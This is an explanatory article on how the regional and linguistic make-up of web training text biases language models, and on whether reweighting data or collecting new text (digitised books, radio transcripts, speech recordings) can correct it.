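Unlike a country-code domain, spelling gives a clue to a writer's origin on .com pages too, but writers in different countries can share a spelling convention. Most Indians and Nigerians learn British spelling at school, so the quarter of C4 with British spelling includes their writing as well as that of Britons. The share counted as American also includes British writers who prefer *-ize* to *-ise*.

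The same preference appears in the models. GPT-4o's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, uses an average of 2.57 tokens for the British word in a vocabulary pair and 2.21 for the American one. Nayeem and Rafiei compared the probabilities that ten small and medium-sized models gave to sentences such as "The word is colour" and "The word is color", using only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. Every model gave the American version a higher probability in every pair. For the untuned version of Llama 3.1, the average gap in log probability was 0.189 per token, which would make the American version of a six-token sentence about three times as likely (*e*^(6 × 0.189) = 3.1).

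Finally, they put 600 questions to ten chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. When the prompt asked for an answer in English, DiAlign classed 66% to 79% of each model's answers as American. When it asked for British English, the American share of answers to search-engine questions fell from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o, but only from 74% to 70% for StableLM, a small British model. DiAlign had mislabelled about 10% of the BBC passages as American, so probably some, but not most, of the answers it classed as American were British.

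A bias that appears at every stage could start in the corpus and carry through to later stages, or each stage could add its own bias. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that telling these two possibilities apart would require retraining models on rebalanced data.

### Countries that models leave out

An earlier study looked at which countries models mention. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, gave ten models of the GPT and LLaMA families 955 variations on the prompt "I live in" and recorded the probability of each of 127 countries coming next. They counted a country *x* as erased if

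*p*_true(*x*) / *p*(*x*) > 3,

where *p*_true(*x*) is the country's share of English speakers and *p*(*x*) is the model's probability. In other words, its representation ratio is below one-third.

All ten models heavily underpredicted Eswatini, Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda and Madagascar relative to their English-speaking populations. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Per English speaker, Canada's probability was about 35 times Pakistan's.

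The team measured severity by summing *p*_true(*x*) × log(*p*_true(*x*) / *p*(*x*)) over the erased countries, where *p*_true is a country's share of English speakers and *p* is the model's probability for that country. GPT-NeoX scored 0.46. Replacing the model's probabilities with each country's share of mentions in the Pile, the corpus behind GPT-NeoX, gave the same score. When the team compared the model with the Pile's mentions instead of English speakers, it scored only 0.08, which means it had closely reproduced how often its corpus named each country. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

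The correlation is strong, but Schwöbel and colleagues point out that they did not establish its cause experimentally. Tokenisers may contribute, because a three-token name like Uganda tends to get a lower probability than a one-token name. The baseline is also debatable. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes that if 10% of English speakers are Indian, the baseline treats a model as fair when it completes the sentence with "India" 10% of the time.

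Frequency also seems to matter for richer descriptions. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) asked the open model OLMo-7B about food and clothing in 110 cultures and searched its training data for the answers. The model had memorised a greater number of specific items for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some that appeared rarely.

### Missing facts and weak languages

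When a current model gets a question about Nigeria wrong in Yoruba, it may lack the fact or may not handle Yoruba well. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by asking 100 questions in five languages about population and health statistics for three countries. The table shows average accuracy across eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for two of the languages.

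| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Even in English, the models did far worse on questions about Nigeria. The three strongest scored 66% to 79% on the American and British questions but no more than 29% on the Nigerian ones. Letting models answer Yoruba questions in English raised accuracy on Nigeria by only 1.9 points, so the models seem mostly to lack the facts.

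The corpora behind the leading models are secret, so outsiders can't check how often these facts appear in them. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, and Common Crawl rarely saves PDFs. Timing may also exaggerate the gap, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a survey whose final report appeared in 2025, perhaps too late for some models' training data. The team replies that models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, but they tested this with only three questions.

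The scores for the United States and Britain are nearly equal, even though there is much more text online about the United States. Beyond some point, extra text about a country seems to add little to a model's knowledge of such facts. Countries with very little text may therefore gain the most from more of it.

The gap also depends on the type of fact. In English-only tests covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. Its corpus evidently contained plenty about Africa's capitals, leaders and landmarks, which foreigners also write about.

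Tests that use different questions for each continent give conflicting results. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on lists of facts from Wikipedia, found that models did worst on Africa and Asia. But in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the Italian model Velvet-14B answered 66% of questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe, and the small Swiss model Apertus-8B did 9 points better on Africa. The questions about Africa may have been easier. NaijaFacts largely avoids this problem by using the same questions for each country.

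Giving a model documents to consult may not close such gaps. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tested models on facts about companies from 15 stock indices and found that documents helped on average, but the benefit depended on what a model had already learned.

### Changing only the training text

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) provide the clearest evidence on regional text. They trained small models from scratch, each on the same amount of English-language news (41.9 billion tokens) from a single continent. The African news came from Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana and Tanzania, and the European news from Britain and Ireland. Each model predicted unseen news from its own continent better than news from the others. Leaving one continent out of a mixed corpus also made the model worse at predicting that continent's news.

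The regional make-up of training text therefore affects models even when all of it is in English. However, predicting news well depends on local names and newspaper style as well as knowledge. The single-continent models also had at most a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading models.

Experiments on individual facts found a similar effect. *Rewriting History* (2025) consistently made models more likely to learn particular facts by adding documents about them to the training text, and less likely by removing such documents. But models still failed to learn some facts despite the added documents, and learned others even after the relevant documents were removed.

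### How far knowledge crosses languages

If models could apply everything they read in English to other languages, a shortage of Persian or Yoruba text would matter much less. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by training a small English model further on Persian text from FineWeb2. In one version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, so the model could have learned those facts only from English. Each question offered five plausible answers in Persian, so guessing would score 20%.

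| Further training in Persian | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All the text | 46.6% |
| Similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2% |
| Every sentence about the test subjects removed | 32.4% |

Training on all the Persian text added 20.6 points, and removing the sentences about the test subjects reduced the gain to 6.4 points. Over two-thirds of the gain therefore came from facts stated in the Persian text. Part of the rest may reflect the model's improved Persian rather than facts carried over from English.

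Transfer also worked worst for local knowledge. Among facts the model got right in English, it got 41.5% right in Persian when the subject was internationally known, but 25.0% when the subject was Persian, which is no better than the model without Persian training. The English corpus contained little about Persian subjects to transfer. The median Persian subject appeared in it 284 times, compared with about 196,000 times for internationally known subjects.

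Some of the most capable models lose much less accuracy when the language of the question changes. In NaijaFacts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their accuracy on American and British facts when the questions were in Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. This is the best evidence that performance in a language need not be as poor as its small share of the training text would suggest, but it covers only American and British facts. The same two models missed about 70% of the Nigerian facts even in English.

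Models may also recall some local knowledge better in the local language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and found that nearly all had better access to local knowledge in the local language, after accounting for their greater proficiency in English. NaijaFacts found no such benefit for Yoruba, perhaps because Nigeria publishes its statistics mainly in English. The two results are compatible if people write about food and festivals in their own language but rarely about official statistics.

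### Tokenisers, raters and tests

Tokenisers may also contribute to these gaps. They favour American forms, but the preference remained when Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences with equal numbers of tokens. Tokenisers can also pass on the skew of an earlier corpus, because developers build them from text and sometimes reuse them. StableLM's British developer used a tokeniser that splits all 1,813 pairs as GPT-4's does.

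Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, could add its own bias, especially if the people who write and rate the example answers come from a narrow group. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76% of the 28.9 million matching words were American. The share was 81% in the datasets used to teach a model which answers people prefer or which are safe. In all five model families tested, the tuned version favoured American spelling more than the untuned one. This preference nearly doubled in StableLM, from 0.21 to 0.40 per token, but barely grew in Ministral, from 0.21 to 0.23.

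That pattern suggests post-training strengthens the preference, but the untuned models already had it. Tuning may also make a model generally more confident, which would widen any gap between two spellings. We also can't tell from spelling who the raters were. The most American of the 21 datasets, WizardLM's Evol-Instruct, consists largely of text that another language model generated, so its spelling may come from that model's corpus. The leading laboratories do not publish their own post-training data or say much about who produces it.

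Tests can hide these gaps, leaving developers little reason to fix them. North America accounts for 78% of the questions in ListQA, so a 10-point improvement on the rest would raise a model's overall score by only 2.2 points. To help find such imbalances, Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled 277 cultural benchmarks by language and region alongside their audit of FineWeb.

### Speaking a language and sharing its speakers' views

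A model can write good Hindi and still be wrong about how people in India greet their elders or what they think about marriage. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that both global models and models adapted to Indian languages were more accurate about American customs than Indian ones. Adaptation raised the India score of only one model, by 2.6 points, and lowered that model's United States score by 8.5 points.

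The same problem appears with opinions. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which six Indian models matched Indians' values no better than Western models did. An average American survey respondent matched Indians' values more closely than any of the six. However, developers typically make such models by tuning a global one, so the result doesn't show what pretraining on more Indian writing would do.

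*Computational Orientalism* also cites research finding that GPT-4 and China's ERNIE Bot each reflected the dominant norms of the country where it was built. The paper suggests that a developer's location matters only when its training text is largely separate from the Western web. That would explain the difference between the Indian and Chinese results, but ERNIE Bot's developer also controlled its post-training, which could have made it reflect Chinese norms.

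A model may also have learned a local answer and still give the globally dominant one. Asked when the school year starts, it may answer September, which is wrong in Australia and Japan. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to correct this by labelling each article in the training text with its web address, country and continent. On questions whose answer depends on the country, a 3-billion-parameter model given these labels both in training and at test time scored 9.2 points higher than an otherwise identical model never given them. Much of that gain may come from stating the location at test time. A model given the labels only at test time shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 21.4% of paired questions, compared with 24.1% for the model trained with them. The model trained with labels also gained 8.4 points on a test based on opinion surveys from many countries. But the labels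 could not make up for leaving a continent out of the training text.

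## Whether reweighting existing text can correct the skew

Developers can change the sampling weights so that a small language or an underrepresented country makes up more of the training data than it does of the web, without collecting any new pages. This is inexpensive and works up to a point. But a model learns less from each repetition of the same pages, and increasing one language's share reduces the share left for others.

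### Temperature sampling

The usual way to set the weights is temperature sampling. If a corpus contains *n*ᵢ tokens in language *i*, the training software draws text in that language with probability

*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ^α / Σ *n*ⱼ^α,

where the sum runs over all the languages and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares. The temperature is 1/α, so a higher temperature favours small languages.

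Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion English tokens and 1 billion Swahili tokens, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 billion tokens. The table shows the effect of different values of α.

| α | English to Swahili | Swahili's share of training | Epochs of Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 126 to 1 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 8 to 1 | 11.2% | 112 |
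| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 500 |

At α = 0.3, the model would read the Swahili text 112 times without quite finishing the English text once.

These numbers are realistic. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.24 billion Swahili tokens in the FineWeb2 text it used, 200 million in Zulu and 136 million in Shona. According to *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023), the multilingual models XLM-R and mT5 were trained with an α of 0.3, and the earlier mBERT with 0.7. A corpus with a hundred languages leaves less room for each than this example does, but the imbalance can also be much larger. The multilingual corpus mC4 has about 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. With α at 0.3, a trillion-token training run on mC4 would repeat its smallest languages more than 100 times.

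### What a repeated page is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) measured how much repeating text helps by training more than 400 models on English text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once.

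Further repeats were worth less. The team fitted a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have helped as much:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*)).

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and *R*\* is a constant that the team estimated at about 15. By this formula, 1 billion Swahili tokens are worth 3.7 billion after four epochs, 10.5 billion after 16, and 16 billion after 112, which is the most they can ever be worth. About 96 billion of the 112 billion Swahili tokens in the example above would teach the model nothing.

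Repeating text could also do harm, which the formula cannot represent. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, such as those trained for 44 epochs, began to get worse partway through training. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same text ended with a higher loss than the single epoch. The best number of epochs on a fixed corpus also fell with model size, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If that trend continues, the leading laboratories' much larger models would gain even less from repeating a small corpus.

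Both of these studies repeated the entire corpus, but a multilingual model can train on new English text while repeating Swahili. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in more than 2,000 runs at Apple, mixing small amounts of German, French or Swahili with practically unlimited English. The best number of repetitions rose to between 15 and 20, apparently because the new English kept the model from memorising the scarce text. Larger models again began to overfit sooner, but they still reached a lower loss before overfitting. The largest model tested had only 805 million parameters.

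Twenty epochs of the Swahili text would make up 2% of the example run, less than a fifth of the share it gets under temperature sampling at α = 0.3. The limit on useful repeats may be lower still for Shona, which has about a ninth as much text as Swahili. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that smaller datasets lose their value after fewer repeats, in experiments that used between 200 million and 2 billion tokens.

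Loosening a filter may sometimes help more than repeating the pages that pass it. Sedova and colleagues tested this on English pages ranked by a quality classifier. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss was 2.80 when the scarce text came from the top 1% of pages and 2.33 when it came from the top 10%. The broader selection was slightly lower in quality but was repeated less often during training. They did not run this test in a low-resource language, where a looser filter might mostly admit text in other languages.

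Chung and colleagues point out that heavy repetition also creates a privacy risk, because a model is more likely to memorise personal details that appear many times in its training data. In a language with few pages online, that risk falls on the few people who have published in it.

### Capping the repeats

Chung and colleagues designed UniMax to avoid excessive repetition. The developer chooses a total training budget and a maximum number of epochs per language. The software then goes through the languages from smallest to largest and gives each an equal share of the remaining budget, unless that share would exceed the maximum number of epochs, in which case the language gets only the maximum.

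For example, suppose the English and Swahili corpus also had a third language with 100 billion tokens, and the maximum was four epochs. An equal share of the 1,000 billion tokens would be 333 billion, but four epochs of Swahili is only 4 billion, so Swahili gets 4 billion. Half of the remaining 996 billion is 498 billion, which is more than four epochs of the third language, so that language gets 400 billion. English gets the last 596 billion.

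| Language | Share with α = 0.3 | Share with UniMax |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61.5% | 59.6% |
| Third language | 30.8% | 40.0% |
| Swahili | 7.7% | 0.4% |

The cap mainly helps the middle-sized language. It prevents the model from wasting training on repeated Swahili text, but it also returns Swahili to a share not far above its natural one.

That small share may be enough to do some good. Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with temperature sampling on TyDi QA, a test with questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages. UniMax did better on average at all three model sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It also did better in Swahili, even though the model had read less Swahili. The margin was small in the one longer run they report, 83.1 to 82.8. A model trained with English at its natural 47.7% of the text scored only about 1% better in English than a UniMax model trained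 with English at 1%. In Yoruba, the largest model clearly overfit under temperature sampling with α at 0.3, but not under UniMax.

The team also questions whether languages should get equal shares at all. Equal shares give Icelandic as much weight as Hindi, which has far more speakers. They suggest balancing by number of speakers instead. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) describes a more flexible method, in which the developer assigns an importance to each language and software calculates the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Experiments on loss cannot settle how important each language is, so someone still has to decide.

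### Rehydration in FineWeb2

Developers can also reweight pages within a language. Penedo and colleagues did this for FineWeb2 with a method they call rehydration. They grouped near-identical documents across all the crawls, kept one from each group, and recorded each group's size. They then checked what share of documents their quality filters removed at each group size. In French and most of the other languages they examined, the share was highest for documents with either no duplicates or very many.

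Penedo and colleagues used these removal rates to set the weights, a step they call rehydration. Documents from the group size with the lowest removal rate count ten times, those from sizes with above-average rates count once, and the rest fall in between. The team tested each step of the pipeline by training models in nine languages on 350 billion tokens. Rehydration generally raised the models' scores substantially, even in languages where removing duplicates had done little.

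Rehydration may increase the skew between groups of people, which it was not designed to correct. In French, a blog post that nobody has copied and that the crawler has fetched only once counts once, because it has no duplicates. A news agency report that several sites carried can count many times. Pages that have been online for years can also build up duplicates from repeated crawls, so recent authors may again be given less weight.

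### What other languages lose

A model has to fit everything it learns into a fixed number of parameters, so adding languages can make it worse at those it already covers. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality". If the effect is severe, helping small languages makes the model much worse for everyone else, which gives developers a reason not to do it.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found a mild version. They ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted an equation for the loss in a given language:

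*L* = *L*₀ + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^*a* + *B* × *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^*b*.

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in that language. *L*₀, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants. The positive exponent (0.11) means a model needs more parameters as it covers more languages. The negative exponent (−0.04) means it needs slightly less text in each, because it can apply some of what it learns from one language to another.

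To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, or about 3.8 times the computation. Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take only slightly more. The calculation assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training text and doesn't account for repeated text, so it probably underestimates the computation needed to add languages with as little text as Shona.

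Languages also differ in how much text in one helps a model learn another. In one comparison, English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages, and pairs that shared a script generally did better than other pairs. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language tested. Speakers of such languages can expect to benefit less from text in other languages.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found no significant "curse of multilinguality", the drop in performance when a model is trained on more languages. Its models had 3 billion parameters and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, always with 40% English, while the number of other languages increased from 25 to 400. When those languages kept their natural shares, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature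 sampling, which gives smaller languages a larger share, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, about 1.2%. Scores on English tests fell by about one point, within the margin of error.

When languages are sampled at their natural shares, the added languages supply very little text, so they can displace little of the rest. The harm appears when the developer gives them more weight. Foroutan and colleagues attribute it to models' limited capacity and to noisy text in small languages.

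Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, studied even smaller models, with up to 590 million active parameters, and found that adding languages worsened performance in the original ones much less when the model could store more. They used a design in which each part of a model contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and activates only one for each token, so the model can store more without doing much more computation. When they expanded the training text from 12 to 200 languages, the average loss in the original 12 rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.014 in one with 32 experts.

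A developer who adds languages to a model and tracks only the average loss could make the model worse in most of its original languages without noticing. Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times the computation, the average loss in the original 50 languages returned to its earlier level, but the loss was still higher than before in 32 of them. Returning all 50 to their earlier levels took 2.32 times the computation.

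Some of the loss in performance may come from bad data rather than from multilingual training itself. Foroutan et al. and Dag et al. both chose additional languages by how much text each has in FineWeb2, but for some languages most of that text is mislabelled.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the curse of multilinguality is not inevitable. Models represent words and sentences as points in a space with many dimensions. The paper proves that the number of dimensions needed to keep languages distinct, while placing translations of the same idea close together, grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions would be enough for 7,000 languages. The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but not how much text a model would need to find it, and small languages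 have little text.

### What open models do

Developers of open models now tend to limit repetition. When Glocker and colleagues trained English models further on 12 other languages, they used a modified version of UniMax that allowed at most six epochs. They trained on the Swahili, Zulu and Shona text six times, and on the Swedish and Persian text once. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the open model OLMo 3's developers capped repetition at four to seven epochs, while Microsoft's Phi-4 benefited from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text.

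Concentrating on a few languages can work very well. Glocker and colleagues' models, some with only 180 million parameters, matched or beat 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on most of their target languages, but did worse in English. The tests measured grammar and text prediction, not knowledge of Tanzania or Zimbabwe.

Other developers train on very little text in languages besides English. Longpre and colleagues report that only 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were not English. Google lets anyone download its Gemma models but has not published the mix of languages it used to train them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the leading laboratories correct the skew in web text or add to it.

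### Balancing countries within a language

Weighting text by language does not correct the imbalance between Nigerian and American English. Dunn and Adams raise the possibility of weighting text by country, so that each country's share of a corpus matches its share of the world's population. A country's weight would be its population share divided by its corpus share.

In their web corpus, South Asia would get a weight of 8.6 and Eastern Europe 0.09, so each South Asian word would count almost 100 times as much as each Eastern European one. Repetition quickly becomes a problem here too. The corpus contains about 450 million South Asian words. To match South Asia's 23.3% share of the population, a training run of a trillion words would need 233 billion South Asian words, which means going through the available text more than 500 times, though a larger corpus would require fewer passes.

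Some of the weights would be misleading because the corpus leaves out .com sites. The United States and Canada would get a weight of 3.4, so a developer who applied it to a full crawl would more than triple the pages under .us, even though the crawl already contains a huge amount of American text.

The same problem affects any attempt to balance English by country. Al Ghussin and colleagues could trace only about 19% of FineWeb's English documents to a country. If a developer gave Nigerian pages a weight of ten, a newspaper with a .ng address would count ten times, while a Nigerian blogger with a .com address would count once, the same as a blogger in Ohio. The weight would raise Nigeria's share but also change which Nigerians the model learns from. Weighting could also amplify people from other countries, since extra weight for Mali would apply to foreigners' pages under .ml.

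Software could guess the country of the remaining pages from their text, but place names and spelling are weak clues to where an author lives.

The developer must also decide what to balance towards. The amount of web text in Dunn and Adams's corpus correlates best with population after an adjustment for internet access. Adjusting for income instead gives a correlation of 0.28, which is lower than with no adjustment. But a good fit with existing text is a poor reason to choose a target, because the purpose of reweighting is to change the mixture, and balancing towards internet users would again leave out people who are offline.

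### What weights cannot add

Reweighting can amplify only people whose writing is already in the corpus. If nobody in a district has published on the open web, there is no text of theirs to upweight, and giving more weight to a blog from a neighbouring district doesn't supply their own accounts.

Weighting a whole language more heavily doesn't change the proportions within it. If three-quarters of its documents come from Bible sites, three-quarters of the additional training text will too. If one website supplies all of the language's text from a country, a higher weight increases only that website owner's influence in that country's share of the text.

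Giving more weight to text labelled as a particular language also gives more weight to mislabelled documents. Chung and colleagues cite an audit which found that only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi, and that half were in other languages. Repeating that collection ten times would add more documents in other languages than in well-formed Marathi. When Chung and colleagues raised the required language-identification score from 0.70 to 0.95, they lost 86% of the documents labelled Welsh, the largest share for any language.

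Temperature sampling sets each language's weight according to how much text carries its label, so mislabelled text can determine the weights. A developer who relied on FineWeb2's totals, for example, would give Middle High German, which nobody writes any more, a slightly larger share of training than Swahili.

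## Whether collecting new text can correct the skew

A developer who wants a model to learn from people missing from its corpus has to find or create more text. The methods differ widely in cost and in whose words they add. Machine translation can produce trillions of tokens in Indian languages, but speakers of those languages wrote almost none of the content. Recording people who have never published adds many new voices, but only a few million words in each language.

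### Searching old crawls again

Most corpora built from Common Crawl include only part of its text in small languages, because many developers use only some of the crawls. In *UnifiedCrawl*, Tessema, Kedia and Chung (2024) describe a cheap way to collect text in a single language from all of them. Each crawl has an index listing every page's language and position in the archive. The team's software filters the indexes for one language and downloads only the matching pages. Filtering the indexes of 43 crawls costs less than $4 on a rented server.

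*UnifiedCrawl* reports that this produced 4 gigabytes of text in Amharic, the most widely spoken language in Ethiopia, compared with 1.2 gigabytes in mC4. But removing repeated passages cut that by 85%, to about 600 megabytes, or half of mC4's total, so much of the apparent gain came from fetching the same pages many times. When the team trained an older 4.5-billion-parameter model further on this text, the share of Amharic questions it answered exactly right rose from 1.3% to 2.3%.

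The method also depends on Common Crawl's language labels, so it misses every mislabelled Amharic page. The team kept only pages labelled with a single language, and estimates that allowing some text in other languages would have yielded up to six times as much. The excluded pages probably include much of what bilingual people write. Even so, searching old crawls finds more text only by people who already publish on the open web.

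### Books, newspapers and radio

The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. In 2023, Norwegian publishers asked the government for compensation if developers trained models on their works, and the government asked the library to measure how much those works help. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues assembled 26 billion words of copyrighted books and newspapers with the rights-holders' consent. Hindi has roughly a hundred times as many speakers as Norwegian, but *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, reports that FineWeb2 has about 11 billion words of Hindi.

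Digitisation can therefore produce far more text than the web does, but Norway could digitise on this scale because it has a well-funded library and a long history of printing in its own language. Countries with neither would gain much less, so digitisation could widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

The Norwegian team trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same number of tokens, one with the copyrighted works and one without. The model trained with them scored 6.7% higher on average. The copyrighted works may not account for the whole gain, because the team also added text in other languages to keep the proportions constant. When they started from a model already trained mostly on English, the copyrighted works made very little difference.

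The type of text mattered too. Further training on newspapers raised the first model's average score by 6.4%, though some of that gain may come from the extra training itself. Fiction lowered the score by 1.4% but made the model's writing more varied. A developer who judged text only by the average score would leave out novels, which may reveal more about life in a country than its government reports do.

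Some smaller languages also have large printed collections. *Jochre 3 and the Yiddish OCR corpus* (2025) describes software that reads scanned Yiddish with errors in only 1.5% of characters, and a digital library of more than 12,000 books and about 660 million words. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that a search of the Internet Archive returned 156,509 Tamil texts. In one test, the team's software read ten Tamil books, totaling 1,358 pages, in about 14 minutes. At that rate, one machine could read all 156,509 texts in about five months if they were of similar length. The main obstacles are therefore probably scanning and copyright rather than computing. These collections add authors whom the web left out, many of them dead, but only those whom a publisher chose to print.

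Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sunflower* how their organisation, Sunbird AI in Uganda, collected text in about 40 languages spoken there. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work. The team scanned textbooks and out-of-print books, gathered folklore, and used speech recognition to transcribe more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. Together with web pages, Bible translations and some machine-translated sentences, this came to 750 million characters.

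The team trained Qwen 3, an open Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, on this text for about eight hours on eight graphics processors. They then tuned it on about 3,000 examples, most of them translations. Its average BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, rose from 2.9 to 14.4. The model translated better than the older commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages. On a general knowledge test in three African languages, its score rose from 28% to 42%, still well below GPT-4o's 65%.

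That is a large improvement from a tiny corpus, but the results don't show how much of it came from the books and radio and how much from the tuning. The translation test also provides little evidence about how Ugandans talk to one another, because a language model wrote the original sentences in English. Volunteers found that the models generally didn't understand slang.

### Recording people who rarely write

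People who have never written an article can still contribute language by talking into a phone. African Next Voices, a project run by African universities and other organisations, recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports that the Gates Foundation gave the project a $2.2 million grant, and The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025) reports that Meta also contributed.

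Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) collected the Kenyan part, which they describe in *AfriVoices-KE*. They paid 4,777 native speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali for about 3,000 hours of recordings. For a quarter of those hours, speakers read sentences aloud. For the rest, they chose a question or a picture and talked about it for up to 90 seconds. The unscripted recordings capture first-hand speech from people who might write only in English or Swahili, or not at all.

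The South African part has the better evidence of an effect on models. For *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) collected and transcribed 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages, then used the recordings to train Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model. Its error rate in Setswana fell from 223% to 13%. (The rate can exceed 100% because the software can add words that nobody said.) The variety of the recordings also seems to have helped. A model trained on them got 29% of words wrong on an older dataset of people reading aloud, while a model trained on the older dataset got 71% wrong on the new recordings.

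These results are for speech recognition, and neither team tested what the transcripts would add to a pretraining corpus. The larger benefit may be indirect, because a recogniser that transcribes seven out of eight words correctly could turn years of local radio into text, as Sunbird AI has begun to do.

Other speech collections vary in how much text they supply. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages, but only about 1,250 hours are transcribed for speech recognition. Mozilla's Common Voice, in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences, covers well over 300 languages, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025). It has more than 1,183 checked hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, but only nine hours in six South African languages combined. The amount of speech collected seems to depend more on whether someone organises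 a local campaign than on how many people speak the language.

### Millions of words beside trillions of tokens

The table gives the sizes of some of these collections in tokens and compares them with FineWeb's 15 trillion. The conversions use a speaking rate of 120 words a minute and count a token as half a word or three characters. The results are rough, but errors in these assumptions would not change the overall comparison.

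| Collection | Size | Approximate tokens | Relative to FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic pages from 43 crawls | 600 megabytes | 70 million | 0.0004% |
| African Next Voices, 18 languages | 9,000 hours | 130 million | 0.0009% |
| Sunbird AI's corpus, about 40 languages | 750 million characters | 250 million | 0.002% |
| Yiddish digital library | 660 million words | 1.3 billion | 0.009% |
| Copyrighted Norwegian works | 26 billion words | 52 billion | 0.35% |

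If the Gates grant covered all of African Next Voices' costs, the project's recorded speech cost about $240 an hour, or a little over 3 cents a word. At that price, matching 1% of FineWeb would take 10 million hours of recordings and cost about $2.5 billion. Paying people to write might be quicker. A thousand people each writing 1,000 words a day would produce 200 million words in 200 working days, which is three times as many as the African Next Voices recordings contain but only about 0.003% of FineWeb.

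Collecting new text therefore can't make a corpus resemble the world's population, at least with budgets close to today's. But Sunbird AI's results show that a model can learn some Acholi with less than 1% of its training text in the language. Small collections can also be more useful outside pretraining than in it.

One such use is tuning, which the Norwegian team did with nearly 5,000 instructions and answers prepared by research assistants, including many about Norwegian culture. Every model improved, and the gap between those trained with and without copyrighted works narrowed.

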